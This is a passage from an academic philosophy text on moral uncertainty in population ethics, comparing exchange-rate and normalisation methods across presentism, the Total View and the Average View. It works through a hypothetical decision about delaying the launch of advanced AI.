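At a rate of 118, saving one existing person if presentism is true matters as much as saving 118 existing people if the Total View is true. That is hard to believe for anyone whose only doubt is whether future people count. But for someone with 1% credence in the Total View, an error of 20% in the natural rate would reverse the result. The margin for error is also smaller if the future is shorter. If humanity's survival leads to 100,000 more years rather than a million, someone with 10% credence in the Total View should launch now at any rate above about 1.2.

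The main reason for doubt is that the same benefit may matter for different reasons on the two theories. On the Total View, an extra year of good life matters because it adds to the well-being in the world. Many people drawn to person-affecting views think it matters only because it is good for somebody. If that is why Clara's presentist neighbour holds her view, the extra year matters on both theories, but it may not matter equally.

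Tarsney accepts that his method fails in cases like this. He imagines that Clara combines hedonism with a robust moral realism, on which pleasure has value whatever anyone thinks of it, and the broader theory with the idea that morality consists in pursuing whatever we happen to value. She then has no obvious reason to think a hedon is worth the same on both theories. The natural rate is therefore much better supported for someone who sees presentism as the Total View applied to fewer people than for someone who sees it as a rival account of why well-being matters.

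### Hedden's population case

The Average View causes more trouble, even though it depends only on well-being and the number of people. Hedden considers a policy that would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If the average starts at x, the total rises from 6 billion x to 12 billion x, while the average falls by x/2. If we add the two theories' values without rescaling, the policy ranks above the status quo unless credence in the Average View exceeds 99.99999999%, a result Hedden calls crazy.

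Setting the exchange rate so that the total and average views value a benefit to one person equally gives a more moderate answer. One unit of average well-being is then worth as many units of total well-being as there are people. This rate is difficult to fix because the policy changes the number of people.

| Population at which the views match | Loss on the Average View, in Total View units | Gain on the Total View | Credence in the Average View needed to reject the policy |
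|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5x | 6 billion x | 99.99999999% |
| 6 billion | 3 billion x | 6 billion x | 67% |
| 12 billion | 6 billion x | 6 billion x | 50% |
| 24 billion | 12 billion x | 6 billion x | 33% |

Someone who matches the views at the pre-policy population needs twice as much credence in the Average View to reject the policy as someone who matches them at the post-policy population. Adding the views' values without scaling them is equivalent to matching the views at a population of one.

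Sepielli's early proposal failed because of the same problem. He suggested finding three outcomes for which the theories agree about the ratio of the gaps in value between them, and then treating those gaps as equally large on both theories. For example, the Total View and the Average View agree that, in a world with one person, the gap between a happiness of 10 and one of 4 is three times the gap between 4 and 2. Equating those gaps makes a unit of the average worth one unit of the total. But the views also agree about this ratio in a world with two equally happy people, where equating the gaps makes a unit of the average worth two units of the total. These exchange rates are inconsistent, and Sepielli has since given up the proposal.

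In the one-year delay case, a single choice can yield two very different exchange rates, depending on which outcome's population is used to match the views. If the launch kills everyone, about 108 billion people will ever have lived. If humanity survives and future people live for 70 years each, about 100 trillion will. Suppose someone is unsure only between presentism and the Average View, which favours waiting. If she matches the views at 108 billion people, she needs about 92% credence in the Average View to favour waiting, but if she matches them at 100 trillion, she needs just over 1%.

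Hedden thinks it natural that the Total View starts to outweigh the Average View at some population size, since the Total View's stakes grow with the number of people added. With equal credence in the two theories, if they are matched at a population of 6 billion, halving average welfare becomes worthwhile once the new population exceeds 18 billion. If they are matched at 24 billion, the new population must exceed 36 billion. He objects that nothing in either theory favours matching them at one size rather than the other. We could choose a size by asking what a person torn between the theories ought to do, but he has few intuitions about that and suspects the same is true of most readers. He therefore thinks the rule is of little use.

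MacAskill and colleagues reply that if one theory dominates the sum, that does not count against the comparison. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until calculations ruled it out, that hypothesis would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but nobody would have concluded from this that destroying the planet was less bad than it seemed.

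This is a good answer to the complaint that the unscaled result is crazy, but it doesn't help with the arbitrary choice of population size. Both of Teller's hypotheses put the same value on the planet, and physicists were unsure only whether the test would destroy it. The Total View and the Average View share no such fixed point. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that we would have to pick a particular population size to put the two views on one scale by matching a personal benefit, such as an enjoyable cup of tea, and that it is hard to see how to do so without being arbitrary.

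Tarsney argues that even if the Total View and the Average View are incomparable, other pairs of theories may still be comparable. A person can believe that her duties to her family and to her country are incomparable and still sensibly choose investments by their expected returns. He suggests sorting theories into comparability classes, whose members share enough content to set an exchange rate between them. Someone could add up values within each class and use another rule between classes, such as following the class she finds most plausible.

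The answer would then depend on how the theories are grouped. Suppose someone has 35% credence in presentism, 25% in the Total View and 40% in the Average View. If presentism and the Total View form one class, that class has 60% of her credence, so she would ignore the Average View even though it is the theory she thinks most likely.

A third theory can sometimes set the exchange rate between two others. On Tarsney's account, someone unsure whether only pleasure or only knowledge is valuable can compare the two if she also has credence in a theory that values both and sets a rate between them. A variable-value view might do this for the Total View and the Average View. It values a very large population at close to its average well-being times a ceiling, K. Someone who thinks this view agrees with the Total View about small populations and with the Average View about large ones should therefore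 count a unit of the average as worth K units of the total. If K is 10 billion, she needs about 55% credence in the Average View to reject the policy in Hedden's case. She may well be unsure about K, but she can at least assess it as she would any other part of a moral theory.

### What would make a rate correct

Suppose two people agree about every verdict of presentism and of the Total View but use different exchange rates. It is unclear whether one of them must be mistaken and, if so, about what.

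On Tarsney's account, the exchange rate would depend on the reasons behind the theories' verdicts. His example is Simone, who is unsure between utilitarianism and a sufficientarian theory that gives double weight to the interests of people below some threshold of well-being. The weights alone don't show whether badly-off people count for more than on utilitarianism or well-off people count for less, but the explanation for the weights may. If deprivation is an extra evil on top of the lost well-being, well-off people count the same on both theories and badly-off people count double. If people who have enough can no longer demand equal concern from others, badly-off people count the same on both and well-off people count half. If the double weight has no explanation, Simone can say only that badly-off people count between one and two times as much as on utilitarianism. Tarsney calls this rough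 comparability, and it is still enough to settle many of her choices.

Matching theories by their shared reasons can produce a contradiction. MacAskill and colleagues describe three theories that each value two goods. One values pleasure and knowledge equally, another values knowledge and beauty equally, and the third values a unit of beauty as much as two units of pleasure. If each good has the same value in every theory, a unit of pleasure equals a unit of knowledge, which equals a unit of beauty, which equals two units of pleasure. Tarsney avoids the contradiction by requiring a good to keep its value across theories unless the person has a belief that would explain a change. MacAskill and colleagues object that this requires people to have beliefs about how theories compare, which sceptics say nobody needs. They are right that the method won't persuade a sceptic, but people like Clara,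 who have these beliefs, can still use it.

Jacob Ross explains exchange rates between theories by what it would be rational to choose. If someone unsure between Peter Singer's ethics and traditional morality ought to order a vegetable wrap rather than a veal cutlet whenever her credence in Singer's theory is above about 1%, then on Ross's account the choice matters 100 times as much on Singer's theory as on traditional morality. MacAskill and colleagues think this gets the explanation backwards. If Kate has 20% credence in Singer's view that she must give much of her money to relieve extreme poverty, it seems right for her to give, but that is because we already judge that more is at stake on Singer's view than on common sense.

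MacAskill and colleagues themselves propose a universal scale, which they explain by analogy with mass. Some philosophers think an object's mass consists only in its relations to other objects, such as being twice as heavy as one of them. Others think each object has an amount of mass in its own right, so a world in which everything was twice as massive would be different from ours. MacAskill and colleagues take the second view about choiceworthiness. This allows for amplified theories, since two theories can agree about every ranking and ratio while one attributes twice as much choiceworthiness to everything.

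To show that amplified theories make sense, they describe a woman who thinks her family's welfare matters more than that of strangers and then comes to believe that everyone's welfare matters equally. She might decide that family ties never added any value, so her family matters less than she thought. Or she might decide that she has a similar relationship to all human beings, so strangers matter more. Either way she becomes a utilitarian and ranks options the same way, but more is at stake if she raises strangers to the level of her family. It would be fitting for her to feel disappointed in the first case and to feel a new connection to strangers in the second.

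The same thing can happen with future people. Suppose someone used to think that a life-year for an existing person counts as much as ten for future people, because people who live at the same time have a special tie. She is now unsure between presentism, on which only people with that tie count at all, and the Total View. If she would reach the Total View by extending the tie to everyone, a life-year for an existing person is worth the same on both theories. If she would reach it by rejecting the tie, that life-year is worth ten times as much on presentism as on the Total View. To favour waiting a year, she needs a credence in the Total View of 0.84% in the first case and 7.8% in the second.

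These examples support amplified theories that differ in their reasons. MacAskill and colleagues make the stronger claim that for any theory and any positive number k, there is a distinct theory on which everything matters k times as much. Baker doubts amplified theories that give the same verdicts for the same reasons, and only the analogy with mass supports those. But the analogy requires abstract amounts of choiceworthiness that exist whether or not any option has them. MacAskill and colleagues reply that anyone who believes in moral facts should not object to moral properties, though they accept that theories tied to a different picture of morality may be incomparable with the rest.

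A universal scale would make some exchange rates true, but we would still have to work out which ones. MacAskill and colleagues say we should divide our credence among the amplified versions of each theory, using intuitions and arguments as we would for any other moral question. For example, a version of prioritarianism is far more plausible if it values a year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country about as much as utilitarianism does than if it values that year a million times as much. Such intuitions rule out absurd rates, but it is much less clear how we could use them to choose between 6 billion and 24 billion in Hedden's case.

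Riedener's constructivism does without a universal scale. On his account, no facts about exchange rates exist independently of morally uncertain people. The correct rate for someone is the one she would reach if she deliberated ideally, following norms of good reasoning, about what she ought to do given her uncertainty. She can still be mistaken, because her actual deliberation may fall short of the ideal. If one norm of good reasoning is to change one's beliefs no more than an argument requires, a presentist persuaded towards the Total View by the thought that a person's date of birth is irrelevant should keep her existing valuation of present people, which gives the natural rate of 1. But two people who start from different moral views might deliberate perfectly and still reach different rates.

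A subjectivist goes further and lets a person's actual attitudes determine her exchange rate. For example, one of Sepielli's later suggestions treats a difference on one theory as equal to a difference on another if the person is equally disposed to blame someone for choosing the worse option in each case. MacAskill and colleagues object that such dispositions can vary for irrelevant reasons. If a theory's truth would leave her too depressed to blame anybody, it doesn't follow that little is at stake on that theory.

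Measuring how much blame would be fitting, rather than how much she is disposed to give, avoids this problem but is no longer subjectivist. It also fails when theories disagree about blame itself. Hedden points out that one theory might imply that nobody deserves blame, because blame requires a kind of free will that nobody has. Subjectivism also makes it hard to criticise a convenient exchange rate. A person who wanted to launch now could come to feel that presentist life-years count 200 times as much, and subjectivism would imply that she had made no mistake.

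MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that a person can reasonably endorse various comparisons between theories, and that moral uncertainty therefore doesn't lead straightforwardly to particular practical conclusions. On a universal-scale account or Riedener's, she can also be unsure which comparison is correct. If she averages over the possible exchange rates, the result depends on which theory's units she uses.

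### The two-envelopes problem

In the two-envelope puzzle, one envelope contains twice as much money as the other. You pick one and call the amount inside it x. The other seems equally likely to contain 2x or x/2, which averages 1.25x, so you should apparently swap. But you would reach the same conclusion if you had picked the other envelope.

Suppose someone thinks that a presentist life-year is equally likely to be worth 10 Total View life-years or 1/10 of one. Its expected value is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05 Total View life-years. But a Total View life-year is equally likely to be worth 1/10 of a presentist life-year or 10, so its expected value is 5.05 presentist life-years. Each theory's life-year therefore appears about five times as valuable as the other's when measured in the other's units.

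In the delay case, the choice of units can change the decision. The table assumes that the correct rate does not depend on which theory is true.

| Unit held fixed at 1 | Expected value of a presentist life-year | Expected value of a Total View life-year | Credence in the Total View needed to favour waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Total View's | 5.05 | 1 | 4.1% |
| Presentism's | 1 | 5.05 | 0.17% |
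| Whichever is smaller | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.84% |

Someone with 1% credence in the Total View should launch now if she holds that view's unit fixed, but wait if she holds presentism's unit fixed.

Brian Tomasik's Reducing Suffering essay *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* describes the same reversal in animal ethics. If there is a fair chance that small brains count as much as big ones, small animals seem to dominate the sum because there are so many of them. But one can also argue that more is at stake if big brains count for much more than small ones. Tomasik thinks the ordinary puzzle has a solution but the moral version does not, because different moral theories have incomparable utility functions. In the ordinary puzzle, both envelopes contain money, so each holds a definite amount even if nobody knows what it is.

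With a universal scale, each row of the table would describe a different set of beliefs, not the same beliefs written differently. The top row fits someone who is sure how much is at stake on the Total View but unsure how much is at stake on presentism, and the next row fits someone for whom this is reversed. Once she has assigned a credence to each amplified version of each theory, the sum has only one answer. She may still struggle to say which row describes her, because a belief about the rate alone is compatible with all three rows.

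Another solution is to use the value she knows best as a fixed unit on both theories. If she is confident about how much a year of life matters for people alive today, she is then uncertain only about how much future people count. Suppose she has 98% credence that they count for nothing, 1% that they count a tenth as much as existing people and 1% that they count equally. Their expected weight is 0.011, which is just enough to favour waiting. This works well if she accepts the natural rate between presentism and the Total View, but it does not help if she is unsure of the rate because she thinks the two theories value existing people for different reasons.

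She could also replace the ordinary average with the geometric mean, which for two equally likely rates is the square root of their product. The geometric mean of 10 and 1/10 is 1 whichever theory's units she uses. But it isn't an expected value, so she would treat uncertainty about the rate differently from every other uncertainty in the sum. That conflicts with the argument for maximising expected choiceworthiness, which was that different kinds of uncertainty should follow the same rule.

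Averaging over amplified versions also brings back overpowering, because a version with high enough stakes can determine the sum even if we give it very low credence. MacAskill finds it somewhat plausible that the higher-stakes version should mostly determine the result, but he adds that this depends on the credences, and that following a version with very low credence may be fanaticism.

Someone unwilling to average the rates can keep the whole range and accept an incomplete ranking, as Riedener allows. The choice of units then makes no difference. But if the rates range from 1/10 to 10 and she has 1% credence in the Total View, she would rank neither waiting nor launching now above the other.

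## Setting the exchange rate by the spread of each theory's values

The content-based method needs a change that both theories value for the same reason, and for some pairs of theories there is no suitable change. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of utilitarianism and a prioritarian theory that values a life at the square root of its well-being. A drug would give Annie and Betty nine more good years each. On both theories, saving both women is twice as good as saving one, but equating the value of saving the second woman gives an exchange rate that depends on how many good years the women have already had. If they have each had 16, saving her is worth 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian theory, so one prioritarian unit would be worth 9 utilitarian units. If they have each had 64, saving her adds only about 0.54 on the prioritarian theory, and one prioritarian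 unit would be worth about 17 utilitarian units.

Structural methods ignore the content of the theories. They measure how spread out each theory's values are over a set of options, then rescale the values so that every theory has the same spread. The aim is what MacAskill and colleagues call "equal say", meaning that theories with equal credence should have equal influence on what a person does. Matching the Total View and the Average View in a world with one inhabitant fails this test because the Total View then determines almost every real choice about population. Matching them in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people also fails because the Average View then determines almost all of those choices.

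### Range and variance

Ted Lockhart proposed the best-known structural method in 2000 and called it the principle of equity among moral theories. On each theory, the best available option counts as 1 and the worst as 0. If V(A) is the value of option A on some theory, the formula is:

**range-normalised value of A = (V(A) − lowest V) ÷ (highest V − lowest V)**

This method gives the right answer in Susan's case. If the chimpanzee Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing, treating only Anne scores 1, treating only Charlotte scores 0, and splitting the dose scores 0.98. If Charlotte's welfare counts fully, the scores are 0, 1 and 0.96. With equal credence in the two views, splitting the dose has an expected score of 0.97, and each alternative has 0.5.

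Variance normalisation equalises a different statistic. The variance is the average squared distance of the values from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root:

**variance-normalised value of A = (V(A) − mean V) ÷ standard deviation of V**

Statisticians call the result a z-score and use it to compare quantities measured in different units. Under either formula, the person weights the rescaled values by her credences and adds them up as before. If all the options are equally good on some theory, rescaling its values would mean dividing by zero. Those values can stay as they are, because they cannot affect the ranking.

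### What counts as equal say

Lockhart defended his principle as a way to make theories compete fairly, like counting every citizen's vote equally however strongly each citizen feels. Amartya Sen, writing about people's preferences, and Andrew Sepielli, writing about moral theories, objected that the choice of statistic is arbitrary. One could just as well equalise the distance from the mean to the best option, or from the mean to the worst.

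MacAskill and colleagues reply that some statistics favour theories whose values are distributed in a particular way. Suppose that on one theory most options are about equally good and a few are disastrous, while on another most are about equally bad and a few are excellent. The second is the first turned upside down, so neither should have more influence. But the mean is close to the best option on the first theory, so equalising the distance between the mean and the best option across theories stretches the first theory's values enormously. Range and variance treat the two theories alike.

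Equalising the theories' ranges has its own bias, towards theories that sort options into two classes. Someone might have 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from forcing 10 billion people into lives of agony up to saving 10 billion lives, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong and no wrong act is much worse than another. If the two theories' ranges over all possible options are set equal, a lie is about as bad on the absolutist theory as the 10 billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. She then must not lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family. MacAskill and colleagues point out that this would hold even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

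Equalizing the theories' variances instead of their ranges reduces the bias but may not remove it. Suppose there are 100 options. The absolutist theory gives half of them 0 (wrong) and half of them 1 (right), while the utilitarian theory gives 98 of them 0, one of them 100 and one of them −100. The absolutist difference between right and wrong is then worth 200 utilitarian units if the ranges are equalized, but only about 28 if the variances are.

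Two general arguments also support variance. The first is that a theory on which every option is equally good has no influence on any choice, so a theory's influence can be measured by how far its values are from a uniform list, in which every option has the same value. For example, if a theory gives two options the values −4 and 1, the nearest uniform list gives both the mean, −1.5, and the squared distance to it is 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5. With any number of options, the squared distance is the number of options times the variance, so theories are equally far from uniformity when their variances are equal.

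This argument assumes that distance means straight-line distance. If distance means the largest difference on any single option, the same reasoning favours equalising the range. If distance means the sum of the differences, the reasoning favours equalising the average distance from the median.

The second argument considers a person who does not yet know how her credence will be divided among theories. If her credence in one theory rises slightly, her choices become slightly better by that theory's standards. Theories have equal say if the expected improvement, measured on the normalised scale, is the same for each. MacAskill and colleagues report a proof that only variance normalisation achieves this.

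*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, reaches a more cautious conclusion. It shows that reasonable assumptions can also lead to range or the median rule on the first approach, and to equalising the average difference between pairs of options on the second. Variance is the only statistic that both approaches can yield, so the three philosophers tentatively prefer it. The online essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which presents joint work with the same three, reports that the search for a principled method failed "in a certain sense". The case for variance over range is decent, but it depends on a choice of geometry that no moral theory determines.

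### The delay case with two options and with three

In the one-year delay case, launching now is better by 7.4 life-years per person on presentism, and waiting is better by 6.94 × 10¹² life-years in total on the Total View. With only these two options, each gap is its theory's full range, so range normalisation sets both to 1. Variance normalisation also makes them equal, since the standard deviation of two values is half the gap between them. Waiting is therefore the better choice only if credence in the Total View exceeds 50%. The threshold is 0.84% when a life-year counts the same on both theories.

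As Greaves and Ord note, normalising over just the two options being compared removes every difference in stakes between theories. The size of the future therefore no longer matters, and the threshold would still be 50% if waiting were better on the Total View by only one life-year.

A third option is never to launch. Under Presentism, it is worth 40 life-years per person. For the Total View, we assume that humanity without advanced AI has a 50% chance of the same long future of 7 × 10¹⁵ life-years.

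| Option | Presentism, life-years per person | Total View, life-years | Presentism, range-normalised | Total View, range-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,260 | 6.310 × 10¹⁵ | 1 | 0.9975 |
| Launch in a year | 1,252.6 | 6.317 × 10¹⁵ | 0.9940 | 1 |
| Never launch | 40 | 3.500 × 10¹⁵ | 0 | 0 |

The calculation for range has three steps:

- On presentism, launching now is better than waiting by 7.38 ÷ 1,220 = 0.00605.
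- On the Total View, waiting is better by 6.94 × 10¹² ÷ 2.817 × 10¹⁵ = 0.00246.
- Waiting wins if the credence in the Total View is above 0.00605 ÷ (0.00605 + 0.00246), which is about 71%.

Using variance gives almost the same result. The standard deviations are about 573 life-years per person and 1.33 × 10¹⁵ life-years, so the gaps are 0.0129 and 0.0052. The threshold is again about 71%.

Never launching is the worst option on both theories. Yet someone with 60% credence in the Total View should wait if the only options are launching now and launching next year, and should launch now if never launching is also an option. Adding that option makes the range of values 165 times as wide on presentism and 406 times as wide on the Total View, so the Total View's reason for waiting loses more weight than presentism's reason for launching now.

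The threshold also depends on how bad it would be never to launch, even though neither theory chooses that option. The next table varies the chance of a long future if nobody ever launches. Never launching remains the worst option on both theories in every row.

| Chance of a long future without advanced AI | Credence in the Total View needed, by range | By variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 85% |
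| 50% | 71% | 71% |
| 85% | 24% | 24% |
| 90% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Someone deciding between this year and next would therefore have to investigate humanity's prospects in a world she has already ruled out. The method has the same weakness in Susan's case. Splitting the dose is her best option only because she could also give Charlotte the whole dose, which nobody would recommend. Without that option, the remaining two tie at equal credence. If she is 51% confident that Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing, then under this method she should give Anne the whole dose, the same verdict that counts against the median rule.

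Some defect of this kind is hard to avoid because of Arrow's theorem, and MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept dependence on the menu. A person whose preferences shift with the menu might agree to a series of trades that leaves her worse off, but they cite recent work arguing that cyclical preferences do not expose anyone to this. Their replies make the dependence less dangerous, but they give no reason why a worthless option should affect whether someone launches advanced AI this year.

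### Normalising over every possible option

The obvious solution is to normalise once, over a much larger set than the options at hand. Sen calls this approach "broad", and calls normalising over only the options at hand "narrow". MacAskill and Ord have defended both. They lean towards narrow methods in their book with Krister Bykvist and prefer broad ones in their article with Cotton-Barratt.

The article criticises narrow methods for producing cycles. When options are offered two at a time, a narrow method always picks the one favoured by the theories that have most of the credence. The person choosing between Small, Happy and Large would then end up in the same cycle as in the vote by credence. This cannot happen with a broad method, because it fixes the exchange rate in advance.

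It is much harder to say what the broad set contains. Range normalisation needs a best and a worst option, and the Total View, whose values are unbounded, has neither. Limiting the set supplies both, but the result then depends on where the limit is drawn. Suppose the possible options differ only in whether existing people live 40 or 1,400 more years and whether a future of 7 × 10¹⁵ life-years happens. Range normalisation over these options favours waiting only with at least 85% credence in the Total View. If the set also includes a future a thousand times as long, the requirement rises to 99.98%. As the imagined futures get longer, the Total View's influence over the actual choice shrinks towards zero.

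Some theories with unbounded values still have a finite variance. Suppose half of all options are worth 1, a quarter are worth 2, an eighth are worth 3, and so on without end. The mean and the variance are both 2. If the values double each time instead of rising by 1, the mean is infinite, so the variance is undefined. The variance is finite only if extreme values become rare quickly enough.

The phrase "half of all options" assumes a measure, which is a rule that gives every set of options a size, with the full set having size 1. Variance also depends on a measure, even when there are only a few options. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, one theory gives four options the values 18, 16, 6 and 0, and another gives them 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both variances are 54. If the last option is split into two with no morally relevant difference between them, such as flicking a switch left or right,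 and every option is counted equally, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory loses influence. If the measure instead divides the original option's size between the two new ones, the variances stay at 54.

That solves the counting problem for any measure, so it gives no reason to prefer one measure to another, but the choice matters a great deal. In the set of options just described, suppose that half the measure goes to options in which existing people live 1,400 more years, and that this is independent of whether the long future happens.

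| Share of the measure on which the long future happens | Credence in the Total View needed to favour waiting, by variance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 85% |
| 1 in 100 | 52% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.4% |

If long futures are rare in the set, the Total View's values are less spread out, so each life-year counts for more after rescaling.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose averaging the variance over the sets of options a person might face, weighting each set by her fundamental prior probability of facing it, which at least gives the weights a definite meaning. They prefer this to normalising over all conceivable options partly because, on some theories, such as necessitarianism, an option's value depends on what else is available. But few people could say whether their prior probability of deciding humanity's long-term fate is closer to one in a hundred or one in a million.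 MacAskill and colleagues favour narrow methods partly because nobody can tell where an option stands among all possible ones.

### Overpowering under structural methods

Overpowering is harder to produce when theories have equal say, but Greaves and Ord find that it can still happen. Whether it does depends on the statistic, the set of options and, if the statistic is variance, the measure. Greaves and Ord omit the calculations, which they consider messy and not especially illuminating, and say it is an open question whether the Total View would overpower its rivals in realistic cases of extinction risk or space settlement. The last rows of the two preceding tables show examples of overpowering, with a threshold of about 1.4% on either a narrow or a broad method.

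They also say that a structural approach cannot avoid the weaker form of the effective repugnant conclusion. This is true of any exchange rate fixed in advance, but a narrow method can avoid the conclusion when the two populations are the only options. Someone with 1% credence in the Total View and 99% in the Average View would prefer the small, happy population however large the other one was. But she would also ignore the future in every two-way choice about extinction on which those theories disagreed.

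### Whether a choice can matter more on one theory

Jacob Ross and Sepielli object that some choices clearly matter more on some theories than on others, and that Lockhart's principle rules this out. Hedden gives the example of creating ten billion people on another planet, each less happy than the average person on Earth by no more than the discomfort of a hangnail. This hardly changes anything on the Average View, but it is an enormous improvement on the Total View. Under Lockhart's principle, the stakes are equal on both views. Hedden doubts that stakes can be compared across theories at all, so he claims only that nothing supports treating them as equal.

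Sepielli adds that narrow normalisation gives inconsistent comparisons from one choice to the next. When the delay case has two options, the gap in value between launching now and waiting is the same size on presentism as on the Total View. When a third option is added, the presentist gap is about two and a half times the Total View's, even though neither launching nor waiting has changed.

MacAskill and colleagues give both objections the same answer. They offer normalisation as a way to decide what to do when there is no fact about how theories compare, and so no fact about which theory has more at stake. They do not offer it as an account of how theories really compare. They agree with Sepielli that fairness would be a bad argument for a real comparison, since a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly.

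Broad normalisation allows stakes to differ between choices, but Hedden thinks it still distorts theories on which nothing matters very much. Someone might believe that some acts are better than others, but never substantially better. Giving that theory the same maximum and minimum as utilitarianism turns its small differences in value into very large ones. MacAskill and colleagues could reply that "substantial" has no meaning across incomparable theories, but many people would say they understood the view before anyone rescaled it.

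Their defence also limits where the method applies. MacAskill and colleagues think that presentism and the Total View are comparable, so on their account the natural rate applies for someone torn between those two theories, and neither 50% nor 71% is the right threshold. If she also has credence in a theory that isn't comparable with them, they would keep presentism and the Total View on their common scale and equalise the variance of that whole scale with the variance of the other theory, because normalising the two separately would discard a comparison she already had.

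## Views that do not fit into a sum

An exchange rate converts one theory's numbers into another's, so it can't help with a theory that has no suitable numbers. Many views about creating people lack them. Depending on the view, an option's value may vary with the alternatives, certain populations may be incomparable, creating a happy person may be merely permissible, or no amount of one good may outweigh another. Hedden doubts that any single framework can represent every moral theory worth taking seriously. If he is right, maximising expected choiceworthiness can't be a general rule, though it may still work for some of these views.

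### When the alternatives change who counts

Necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whichever option is chosen, so the number it gives an option depends on what else is available. Suppose a town of 100 adults has two plans for spending the gains from automation, and the same 100 children will be born under either. A third possible outcome, a year of political deadlock, is bad for everyone and leads couples to delay having children, so 100 different children are born.

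| Plan | Adults | Children | Value if only the first two are available | Value if all three are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | 100 at 50 | 100 at 60 | 11,000 | 5,000 |
| Pensions | 100 at 52 | 100 at 20 | 7,200 | 5,200 |
| Deadlock | 100 at 40 | 100 others at 20 | – | 4,000 |

With two plans, Schools is better by 3,800. With three, no child exists on every option, so only the adults count and Pensions is better by 200. Someone who divides her credence between necessitarianism and the Total View should choose Schools from the first two plans whatever her credences are. Once deadlock is possible, she needs more than 5% credence in the Total View to choose Schools. Narrow normalisation has a similar defect, but here necessitarianism itself causes the problem, and no exchange rate can remove it.

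AI policy makes such cases normal. Which child a couple has depends on exactly when they conceive, and a technology that changes where people work and whom they meet will soon affect nearly every conception. In the one-year delay case, children already conceived but not yet born will exist under either option. At about 130 million births a year, there are roughly 100 million of them, or just over 1% of people alive. Almost nobody conceived later will exist under both options, so under necessitarianism it makes no difference whether people in later centuries flourish or suffer.

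One repair is to compare options two at a time and count the people who exist in both, a view that Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, calls comparativism. The comparison between Schools and Pensions then no longer depends on deadlock. But pairwise comparisons can go round in a circle, as in this case from Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*:

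| Option | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Never exists | Never exists |
| 2 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 3 | 95 | 125 | 125 |

Option 2 is better than option 1 by 5, because Adam is the only person in both. Option 3 is better than option 2 by 30, because the same three people exist and their total is higher. Yet option 1 is better than option 3 by 5, again because only Adam counts, so it is impossible to assign each option a single value that fits all three comparisons.

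Thomas handles cycles with a voting rule called beatpath. It treats each margin as the strength of a reason, and a chain of reasons is as strong as its weakest link. The chain from option 2 to option 3 has strength 30, while the chain back, through option 1, has strength 5, so option 2 is impermissible. The chains between options 1 and 3 are equally strong in both directions, so either is permissible.

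A cycle in one theory does not always produce a cycle in the combined ranking. If a unit of well-being is worth the same on both theories, the margins can also be weighted by credence and summed, one pair of options at a time. On the Total View, option 3 is better than option 1 by 245. Someone with more than 2% credence in the Total View and the rest in comparativism therefore gets a ranking without a cycle, with option 3 first, option 2 second and option 1 last.

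### Incomparable populations

Someone who thinks it is neutral to create a happy person may mean that doing so makes the world not better, worse or exactly as good. Critical-range views make this idea precise by using the critical-level formula, n × (w − α), with a range of values for α instead of one. *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (Nebel 2015) states the rule that one population is at least as good as another only if its value is at least as great for every α in the range.

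If α ranges from 0 to 5, adding 1,000 people at welfare level 3 to an existing population is worth +3,000 when α is 0 and −2,000 when α is 5, so the larger population is neither better nor worse. The two are not equally good either, since making 100 of the existing people in the larger population better off by 1 each would still not make it better than the smaller one.

This kind of neutrality can also hide serious losses. If adding the 1,000 people takes 5 units from each of the existing 100 people, the change is worth +2,500 or −2,500, and the result is still not worse. Thornley (2023), in *Papers in Population Ethics*, considers a more extreme version of this one of the two strongest objections to critical-range views. Nebel, following Broome, finds these views arbitrary for another reason. Incomparability is plausible when different values conflict, as when a young man must choose between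 fighting in a war and caring for his mother, but adding happy people seems only to add more of one value.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest including incomplete theories in the sum by replacing each one with all its coherent completions, which are complete rankings that agree with the theory wherever it ranks the options. One option is better overall than another only if it has higher expected choiceworthiness on every completion.

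The one-year delay shows how this might work. Suppose future lives last 70 years, the critical range runs from 0 to 100, and the completions are the critical-level views in that range. Someone with 10% credence in the critical-range view, 10% in the Total View and 80% in presentism should wait, because waiting is better by at least 3.4 × 10¹¹ life-years on every completion. If she moves five percentage points of credence from the Total View to the critical-range view, waiting is better by 1.3 × 10¹² life-years at a critical level of 0 but worse by 1.6 × 10¹¹ life-years at a critical level of 100, so she has no verdict on whether to wait.

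MacAskill and colleagues expect that the sum will still give a verdict on most choices when incomparability of this kind is mild. That may be true in daily life, but it is optimistic for choices about AI, where trillions of lives could fall inside the range. They are more worried about radical incomparability. In their example, someone has 99.99% credence in utilitarianism and 0.01% in a view on which one person's well-being is never comparable with another's. She can save 100 lives, worth 1,000,000 on utilitarianism, or spare a different person a headache, worth 1. One completion of the second view makes preventing the headache worth a trillion and saving the lives worth 1. Even at 0.01% credence, that adds 100 million to the case for preventing the headache. Other completions favor saving the lives, so the sum gives no verdict.

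Nebel discusses a radical view in population ethics, Ralf Bader's proposal that populations of different sizes are incomparable. Under the same treatment, any credence in this view would prevent the sum from ranking the options whenever a choice affects the chance of extinction.

In reply, MacAskill and colleagues deny that we must treat each completion as comparable with utilitarianism. Without that assumption, a completion cannot gain influence just by using huge numbers. With range normalisation, for example, saving the lives scores at least 0.9999 and preventing the headache about 0.0001. The reply works in this case, but the result then depends on which options are available.

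### Permission to create, and the asymmetry

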